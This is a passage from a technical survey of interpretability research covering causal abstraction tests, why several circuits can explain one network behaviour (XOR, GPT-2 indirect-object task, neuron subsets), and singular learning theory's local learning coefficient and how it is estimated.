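The first experiment used a network with three hidden layers, trained on hierarchical equality with vectors in place of shapes. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the last hidden layer, which would suggest that the two equality checks are easier to find in earlier layers. But with the nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached an IIA of more than 80% in an untrained network with random parameters.

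In another task the answer was (p and q) or (q and r), where p, q and r are each true if a particular pair of vectors is equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" terms and combines them with "or". Another computes q and "p or r" separately, then checks that both are true. With rotations, the second algorithm fitted better, particularly in later layers. The nonlinear map gave almost perfect scores for both, so the test no longer favoured either.

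Sutter and colleagues also tried the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the pattern is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. Only the two larger models learned this task, but with the nonlinear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. They could also align the algorithm with the two smaller models after full training, although less accurately.

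An untrained language model does not carry out the algorithm, so the perfect score must come largely from the map. This is strong evidence that high IIA means little when the map is powerful enough. Still, not every false alignment is easy to learn. On hierarchical equality, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies the first vector for later use. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this map was too small to represent the one in their proof.

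### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace, a version of the linear representation hypothesis. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA with linear maps roughly followed the model's skill during training, whereas a powerful nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. And if a linear search fails, the network may still compute the variable but store it nonlinearly.

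Geiger and colleagues did not want to build this assumption into the theory because it might rule out meaningful structure. They prefer to allow any invertible map and treat each proposed set of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that this approach needs a further constraint, because experiments can refute almost no hypothesis when the map is unrestricted.

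The constraint could be a penalty on the map's complexity. Researchers would report how IIA rises as the map becomes more complex, rather than only the best IIA that any map achieves. Training seems to make simpler maps sufficient. In the same Pythia model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. This approach assumes that the network's own encoding is simple by the chosen measure, but researchers haven't agreed on a measure or on how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Researchers who train probes had the same debate earlier, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never settled.

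Another option is to require the map to generalise. The main experiments tested maps on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, even the complex map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the complex map remained perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. This requirement assumes that the network encodes the variable in the same way for all names. A network that had memorised a separate rule for each name might fail the test even if the algorithm described every case correctly.

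Generalisation looks the most promising of these constraints, because it distinguished trained from untrained networks without requiring linear representations. However, the experiment with new names tried only one algorithm. To choose between explanations of a working model, researchers also need to know whether false algorithms fail on new names. Even if they do, several algorithms may remain, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one algorithm can align with the same network (see the next section).

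### Matching the intermediate steps

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter standard for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values sᵢ it assigns to each layer i match the network's activations xᵢ over a given distribution of inputs. The algorithm that adds b and c first is behaviourally faithful to the addition network but not explanatorily faithful.

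This standard makes sense only if the network has intermediate steps worth matching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network generalises by using regularities in its training data, and that its internal structure comes to reflect those regularities. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure its "ur-explanation", which a faithful explanation should match.

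An algorithm's variable may be a single truth value, while a layer's activations may be thousands of numbers, so comparing them requires a map between the two. If any map is allowed, the construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof provides one, but if none is allowed, only something close to a copy of the network will match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision, and the way to measure it, depend on what the explanation is for, so their definition leaves the researcher to decide what "closely" means.

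Under one proposed condition, activations represent a property only if the network uses that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. This would exclude untrained networks, because a network that performs at chance has no performance to lose. The condition is less helpful for deciding which of two algorithms a working network implements, because both may rely on the same information.

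An explanation could match every step of a network's computation and still be too complicated for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that humans can generally understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. Their account of generalisation gives the conjecture some support, since a network that handles new cases must have found regularities, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. But a short description can be hard to understand, as in their example of a compressed zip file. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because researchers who fail to find an explanation may not have searched well enough.

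## Is there only one correct circuit for a behaviour?

In a very small network, a computer can list and test every candidate explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using small MLPs they trained on logic gates, which are functions whose inputs are each 0 or 1. They followed both routes that researchers take in larger models. One starts from the network, finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then working out what each part computes. The other, causal abstraction, starts from an algorithm.

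One of their networks had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced it perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fit their activations. That comes to about 45,500 explanations for a function with four possible inputs. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 minimal mappings onto the network with perfect IIA.

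The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 for the smallest networks to about 910,000 for the largest. Training one network on several gates at once did not generally make its explanation unique.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined when a network has multiple circuits for the same behaviour, again using small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. Language models have far larger layers and far harder tasks than these networks, so it is difficult to extrapolate to them from either trend.

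### Redundancy, weak criteria and differences of form

A behaviour can have several candidate explanations for three reasons. The network may contain several routes to the same output, like the network in the first section whose two internal nodes both copied the input. The criteria may be too weak to rule out false explanations. Or the explanations may differ only in form.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to separate weak criteria from differences of form. Let it compute XOR as follows:

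h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We count a value as "on" if it is above zero. Then h₁ is "a or b", and h₂ is "a and b". The last step could be "h₁ and not h₂" or "exactly one of h₁ and h₂". These differ only when h₂ is on and h₁ is off, which never happens on any input, so both fit the network's behaviour perfectly. We can distinguish them with an intervention. If we run the network on (1, 1) but patch in h₁ from (0, 0), the output is 0 − 2 = −2, which is off. If the last step were "exactly one of h₁ and h₂", the output would be on, so the intervention rules out an explanation that the weaker criterion of matching behaviour allowed.

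Other competing explanations fit every experiment. We could call h₁ "on" when it is zero, which turns "a or b" into "neither a nor b", and adjust the last step to match. We can relabel h₁, h₂, both or neither, so each of the two explanations has four versions, for eight in total. Four of the eight are false, and the other four are the same explanation in different notation. None of the eight comes from redundancy, because the network fails if we remove either neuron.

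We can't tell from the totals for the trained XOR network how much each cause contributed, but the causes have different remedies. Stricter tests can remove false explanations, and a definition of equivalence can merge explanations that differ in form. If the network is redundant, a correct explanation has to include all the routes.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their method attaches an adjustable switch to every connection between components. Training the switches aims to keep as few connections as possible, preserve accuracy, and make the rest of the network fail without the kept connections. Switched-off connections carry zero. After one search, they ran another that penalised reusing the same connections.

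On the indirect-object task they obtained two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Both made the right name more probable than the wrong one in 100% of cases. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that either used. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The circuits overlapped more in components than in connections, which fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that different searches recover the same heads.

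Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are alternatives that are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. One of their own controls complicates this, because removing A from the network lowers accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of B's connections remain. A and B therefore do not work independently. Either B depends on the few connections it shares with A, or the other connections left in the network interfere with it.

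They then ran 20 searches, and the resulting circuits had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one of them. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starts had 20 connections in common, so the circuits differ even when the search doesn't push them to. Yet the 11 shared connections alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%.

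These three run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. The head receives no input that could direct its attention, so it attends equally to every position. Wang and colleagues had found that in the intact model this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. It may therefore favour the right name only because the wrong one occurs twice and so has its logit lowered twice. If so, the tiny circuit solves the task by a shortcut, and we can learn little from it about how the whole network does it.

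Whether the three connections are necessary depends on the test. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The three form a single path, which breaks when any one is removed, so losing the path can't be the whole reason for the drop. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three, their search found no good circuit for the task as a whole, but it did find good circuits for each of the two possible orders of the names when they treated these as separate tasks.

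They also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that a circuit's effect on the output is the sum of its connections' effects. There are so many possible circuits that some very different ones must have nearly equal sums. This argument works only if there are more circuits than distinguishable results. In the proof's simplified network, a model the size of GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts, which allow 2¹⁵⁶, or about 10⁴⁷, circuits. If each measurement has 100 distinguishable results, then 24 measurements have 10⁴⁸ possible combinations, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. The theorem also has to assume that the circuits stay close to the full model, because two circuits could match each other and both be wrong. It gives a good reason to distrust narrow tests, but it doesn't show that many circuits would pass broad ones.

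### Every subset of twelve neurons

Cammarata's essay on neurons includes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect, so the chosen ones matter, but perhaps four of them would have been enough, or four others. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated this possibility in smaller models, using groups of neurons small enough to test every subset.

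Each question takes two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer flips if the model then ranks Simba, the intermediate answer, above Scar. Yavuz measured all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

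| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two disjoint subsets | Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and in many cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

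Simple addition could produce this result even if the models contain no duplicate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 1. If the margin starts at 5.5, any six neurons will flip the answer, so two disjoint groups can each do it. If it starts at 6.5, the neurons work in the same way, but flipping the answer takes seven of them, and any two groups of seven must overlap.

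The data roughly fit this description. A model that added up the neurons' separate effects, with some scaling, fitted the results for all subsets well. Disjoint subsets also appeared mostly where the language model was unsure. They flipped 13 of the 15 answers with an initial logit difference below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test. Yavuz also judged disjoint subsets by their logits, without checking what the language model went on to write, and could find alternatives only among the 12 neurons already chosen.

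In a second task, whether the neurons appeared to matter depended on the type of ablation. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, nothing changed. Their activations were nearly constant, typically varying by about 0.12 around a value of about 2.5. Later layers evidently rely on that constant, but there is no sign that it carries information about any particular capital. For the same reason, Miller and colleagues' two ablations gave conflicting results on their compiled transformer.

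### Stricter criteria

Stricter requirements on circuits should remove some of this ambiguity. Chen and colleagues, using another search method, found that the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when circuits only had to score the right name above the wrong one. The overlap rose to 34% when circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Matching the whole distribution rules out more circuits, but it also brings in connections that have little to do with choosing between two names.

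Even together, Wang and colleagues' three criteria don't guarantee a unique circuit. Besides faithfulness and completeness, they required a circuit to be minimal, meaning that each part makes a difference in some test. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can meet all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. This can happen when two components cancel. Suppose one raises the logit difference by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. A circuit with both is minimal, since removing either changes the result. A circuit with neither performs equally well, and it passes the completeness test because that test only removes parts the circuit contains.

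Interventions on the full network can expose the missing pair, just as they exposed the false account of the XOR network, but there are very many interventions to try. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces an MLP's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and for several standard kinds of approximate solution. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes it harder still. Counting all the circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did for tiny networks, is also intractable in general.

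These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They suggest a more modest target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal from the circuit is known to change that output. Such a circuit is easy to find by deleting neurons until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The result may contain many unnecessary neurons, and it depends on the order of deletion.

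Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, a popular search method that removes connections one at a time, works in practice because it finds circuits of roughly this kind. That would also explain why its results are unstable. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC went through the heads in each layer, which doesn't affect what the model computes. The resulting circuits shared 174 of 608 connections.

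### Counting equivalent explanations as one

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define when two explanations are the same. In their terms, a network is an implementation of an algorithm if the algorithm correctly explains it, and two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

In the XOR example, this definition merges the four versions that differ only in what counts as "on", as long as the rules for mapping algorithms onto networks allow such relabelling. It treats "h₁ and not h₂" and "exactly one of h₁ and h₂" as different, because some networks implement one and not the other. Which explanations are equivalent depends heavily on which maps are allowed. If only one exact map is allowed and the explanation is as detailed as the network, no other explanation is equivalent to it. If every map is allowed,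 Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies and almost all explanations of a task become equivalent.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They create variants of each of two models by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Then they check, for each model, whether its internal representations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other model. They measure closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of representations into the other. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds, with two checks per round, the score is

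congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use the same algorithm, each check should be like a coin toss, so s/n is about 1 and the score is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

They first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew, which decided whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each had 100 implementations. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are. On the indirect-object task, models mostly resembled others in their own family. The average was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

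The method could spare researchers from analysing a large model if a small one is equivalent. It helps less in choosing among several circuits in one model, because it needs a circuit as a starting point. For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from those earlier studies. If A and B both qualify as the circuit for a task, a component outside A may be inside B, so altering it may not be harmless.

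### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may be the wrong requirement. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and change what the model does. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Simba" can use either of two disjoint sets of neurons. Engineers often have several models of one system and use whichever suits the task.

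The ambitious view, associated with the AI researcher Leo Gao, is that interpretability should aim to understand fully how networks work. Redundancy is not a serious objection to this aim, because if a network has two circuits that reach the same answer, a full explanation describes both and specifies when each contributes. Explanations that differ only in notation are not a problem either. The obstacle is weak criteria for judging explanations, because a researcher who can't rule out false explanations doesn't yet understand the network, however well those explanations predict the outputs tested so far.

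The two views lead to different approaches when a developer wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model. Deleting one circuit may make the ability vanish on every test prompt but leave another route that those prompts don't use. A pragmatist can test more prompts, which will be enough for many purposes, but to be confident that no route remains, the developer needs to know about all the routes.

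## What does singular learning theory say about a trained network?

The interventions in the last few sections change a network's activations, whereas singular learning theory concerns its parameters. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory to describe statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity measures how much a trained network's parameters can vary before the loss noticeably rises. This could matter for interpretability because two algorithms may fit the training data equally well even though one needs its parameters set much more precisely.

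### Where classical statistics breaks down

Much of classical statistics assumes that models are regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. The second condition means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. A model that fails either condition is singular.

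The model y = (a + b)x from the first section, whose predictions depend only on the sum of a and b, fails both. If the noise in the data has variance 1, all four entries of the model's Fisher information matrix equal the average of x², so the determinant is zero and the matrix has no inverse. Classical formulas use the inverse to calculate how far estimates of a and b are likely to be from the true values, so they cannot be used here.

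Replacing a and b with their sum would make this model regular. Neural networks are harder to make regular because the set of equivalent parameters has different shapes at different points. If the correct output of the two-layer network f(x) = uvx is always zero, every setting with u = 0 or v = 0 is correct, so the correct settings form a cross. At most points on the cross, the parameters can move in one direction without changing the output. At the centre, no direction changes the output to first order, so the Fisher information matrix is zero. Larger networks have similar points. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect.

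### The local learning coefficient

Let L(w) be the population loss, meaning the average loss over all possible data instead of just the training set. Suppose for now that the trained parameters w* are a local minimum of L, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the extra loss at nearby parameters w. As ε goes to zero, the volume of nearby parameters with K(w) < ε follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

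where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. Watanabe derived this law for the whole parameter space and its global minima, and called λ the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. Lau and colleagues restricted it to a small ball around w*, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). The restriction makes the theory more practical because, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes, researchers rarely have access to a global minimum.

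When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. The LLC, λ, is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the permitted error halves. In a regular model with d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller.

We can calculate λ by hand for four tiny models, leaving out constant factors in K, which don't affect it.

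- For K = u² + v², which comes from a regular model with two parameters, the low-loss region is a disc of area πε.
- For K = (u + v)², which comes from y = (a + b)x, it is a strip of width √(2ε).
- For K = u²v², which comes from f(x) = uvx, it surrounds the cross. Inside the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, its area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm comes from the area under the curve v = √ε/u.
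- For K = u⁴, which comes from f(x) = u²x when the correct output is zero, it is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4).

| K | λ | m | Factor by which the volume shrinks when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | about 10 |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.9 |
| u⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2 |

The last example has no free direction, since only u = 0 is exactly right. Its LLC is still half that of a regular model with one parameter, because u⁴ is so flat near zero. The LLC is therefore more than a count of free directions. It cannot be determined from curvature here either, because the second derivatives of u⁴ and u²v² are all zero at the origin.

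Suppose K is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, and the volume element contains the factors u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ · …. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For u²v², both coordinates give 1/2, so m = 2. A sum such as u² + v² must first be rewritten as a product. Substituting u = r and v = rs gives r²(1 + s²), with volume element r dr ds. The factor 1 + s² is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ, and r gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable substitutions exist for every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point), but finding them for a realistic network is usually intractable.

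Lau and colleagues also proved that any smooth, invertible change of parameters that preserves the loss leaves the LLC unchanged. For example, scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights changes the curvature of the loss but not the LLC. The LLC is unusually robust among the quantities that researchers would examine under Yao and colleagues' criterion.

### How the posterior chooses between solutions

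In Bayesian statistics, the posterior probability of parameters w after n training examples is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)), where φ is the prior and Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the integral of this expression over the region, so regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability. The term comes from physics, and *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) relates a network's parameters to the configuration of a physical system and its loss to the system's energy.

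Watanabe's formula for the free energy near w* is, to leading order,

F ≈ n · Lₙ(w*) + λ log n

A rough argument explains the second term. Extra loss K multiplies the posterior density by about exp(−nK), which is close to 1 when K is far below 1/n and close to zero when K is far above it. The region's probability is therefore roughly proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), and V(1/n) is about n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula. The next term is −(m − 1) log log n.

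For a regular model, λ = d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. It can't choose between two solutions within one regular model, because both have the same d. In a singular model, the solutions can have different LLCs. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the logarithm of the posterior odds of solution A over solution B as

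n · (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) · log n

plus smaller terms. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower LLC wins. If they differ, the answer depends on the amount of data.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher. The complex solution has the higher posterior probability when 0.01n > 5 log n, which happens above roughly 4,200 examples.

| Examples n | Benefit of lower loss, 0.01n | Cost of higher LLC, 5 log n | Posterior odds |
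|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,200 | 42 | 41.7 | 1.3 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

With little data, the posterior favours a simple solution over a more complex one with lower loss. As the amount of data grows, the posterior switches quite suddenly to the more complex solution. Watanabe called such switches phase transitions. If networks learn in this way, a new mechanism could appear abruptly once there is enough data for the reduction in loss to outweigh the added complexity.

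"Simple" has a special meaning here. The AI researcher Joar Skalse objected that explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low LLCs is circular. Lau and colleagues accept this and illustrate it with the one-parameter model

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₂ is correct, K is proportional to w¹⁶ near w = 0, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is correct, λ = 1/2. The lookup table is therefore "simpler" for this model. Lau and colleagues suspect that realistic networks behave more sensibly, since their parameters work more like program code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. Until someone shows this, a low LLC does not imply that a person would find the algorithm easy to understand.

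### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate a large network's LLC exactly, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use a tempered posterior, which multiplies the loss by an extra factor β so that the samples spread further from the minimum, and add a term that holds the samples near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network, record its parameters w* and compute its loss Lₙ(w*).
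2. Set β = 1/log n, the value for which Watanabe proved that the average of nLₙ(w) over the tempered posterior matches the leading terms of the free energy.
3. Starting from w*, repeatedly change the parameters by (s/2) · [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus Gaussian noise with variance s. Here s is the step size, and the gradient ∇L comes from a small random batch of data. This method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
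4. Discard the early steps, while the loss is still rising, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract Lₙ(w*) from this average and multiply by nβ.

In a formula, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*))

The earlier examples show why this works. If K = u² + v² and we ignore the localising term, u and v are independent Gaussians with variance 1/(2nβ). The average of K is then 1/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1. For K = u⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/4.

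The researcher has to choose γ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets it so that the samples cover the basin around w* but do not reach neighbouring minima. (The sampler failed to stay local in Pythia-1B, as a later section describes.) If γ is too large, the pull towards w* outweighs the loss. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, for suitable γ, the localised version has the same coefficient as the LLC.

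### How accurate are the estimates?

Most tests of how accurate LLC estimates are use deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinear step. Their loss still has complicated singularities, and Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched these values well in networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the optimal parameter settings, so it is only a lower bound for the randomly chosen settings in that test.

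Hitchcock and Hoogland built a harder test with exact values for individual settings, and used it to compare five sampling algorithms. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical minima but consistently low ones at the most degenerate minima. A version that uses RMSProp to adapt the step size for each parameter worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks more reliably, though its estimates were too high at typical minima. It also failed more obviously when the step size was too large, which is useful when the true value is unknown.

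No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge on such networks. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N.

The errors can be large even with two parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, devised an algorithm that computes the LLC exactly when an equivalent polynomial in two variables can stand in for K. They applied it to small networks that use the same weight matrix in every layer and square each activation between layers:

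| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates were all made with the same sampling settings, and tuning those settings might have reduced the errors. Even so, they put the five networks in the right order.

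An upper bound on the LLC can show that an estimate is too high, even when the exact LLC is unknown. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives such bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a wide range of smooth activation functions. One example is a network with one input, three hidden SiLU neurons, one output and no bias terms, where the correct output is always zero. When all six weights are zero, the bound is 1, compared with 3 for a regular model with six parameters. The bound matches the already known exact values for networks with one input, but it can be higher than the true LLC for networks with two or more.

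The estimates therefore seem more trustworthy for comparisons than as absolute values. In Lau and colleagues' comparisons of ResNet18 image classifiers, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimated LLCs and better accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it did not reveal this difference. Other researchers compare checkpoints of one model, or single attention heads, as in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025; see the next section).

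### Complexity and compression

If a network's parameters can vary a lot without harming its performance, it should be possible to store them less precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose a sender transmits n data points by describing a model and then using it to encode the data. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, there is a code that is longer, by λ log n to leading order, than the ideal code for a sender who already knows the true distribution.

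A less formal argument connects the LLC to quantisation, which rounds every parameter to one of a few levels. With spacing h between levels, each cell of the grid has volume h^d. If this may be no larger than the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ, the bits needed per parameter are

log₂(1/h) ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Comparing volumes doesn't ensure that the cell fits inside the region. For K = (u + v)² and ε = 0.0001, the formula allows a square cell with sides of 0.1, but the low-loss strip is only 0.014 wide. The formula can therefore underestimate the precision that ordinary rounding needs.

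Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each of a series of training checkpoints, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² of about 0.98. Models with higher LLCs were also mostly harder to compress by factorising their weight matrices, but this trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Results from deleting attention heads were too irregular to compare.

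This is encouraging, but both quantities rise steadily during training, so any other quantity that does might fit nearly as well. A stronger test would compare models with the same loss and amount of training but different LLCs. A loss increase of 0.5 is also far from the small-ε limit that the theory describes.

The absolute values are a bigger problem. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in the largest model would mean that less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter is enough. The localising term may explain part of this. A direction in which K = u² should contribute 1/2 to the LLC, but even a perfect sampler would give

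nβ / (2nβ + γ)

With their settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 300, this is 0.08. A direction counts in full only if the loss rises steeply along it compared with the localising term.

### Do the theory's assumptions hold for real networks?

Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than sampling them from a posterior. The LLC still applies, because it describes the loss around w* however training got there. The prediction that training will favor solutions with low LLCs is harder to justify. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis with some evidence, not a theorem. In one of their experiments, transformers could classify strings of brackets either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by counting whether there are equally many of each kind, and both methods fit the training data perfectly. They used susceptibilities, which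 the next section explains, to change the training data so that the LLC of one solution rose relative to the other. This shifted the share of trained networks that used each method, as the theory predicts. The new data could also have affected training in other ways, so the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

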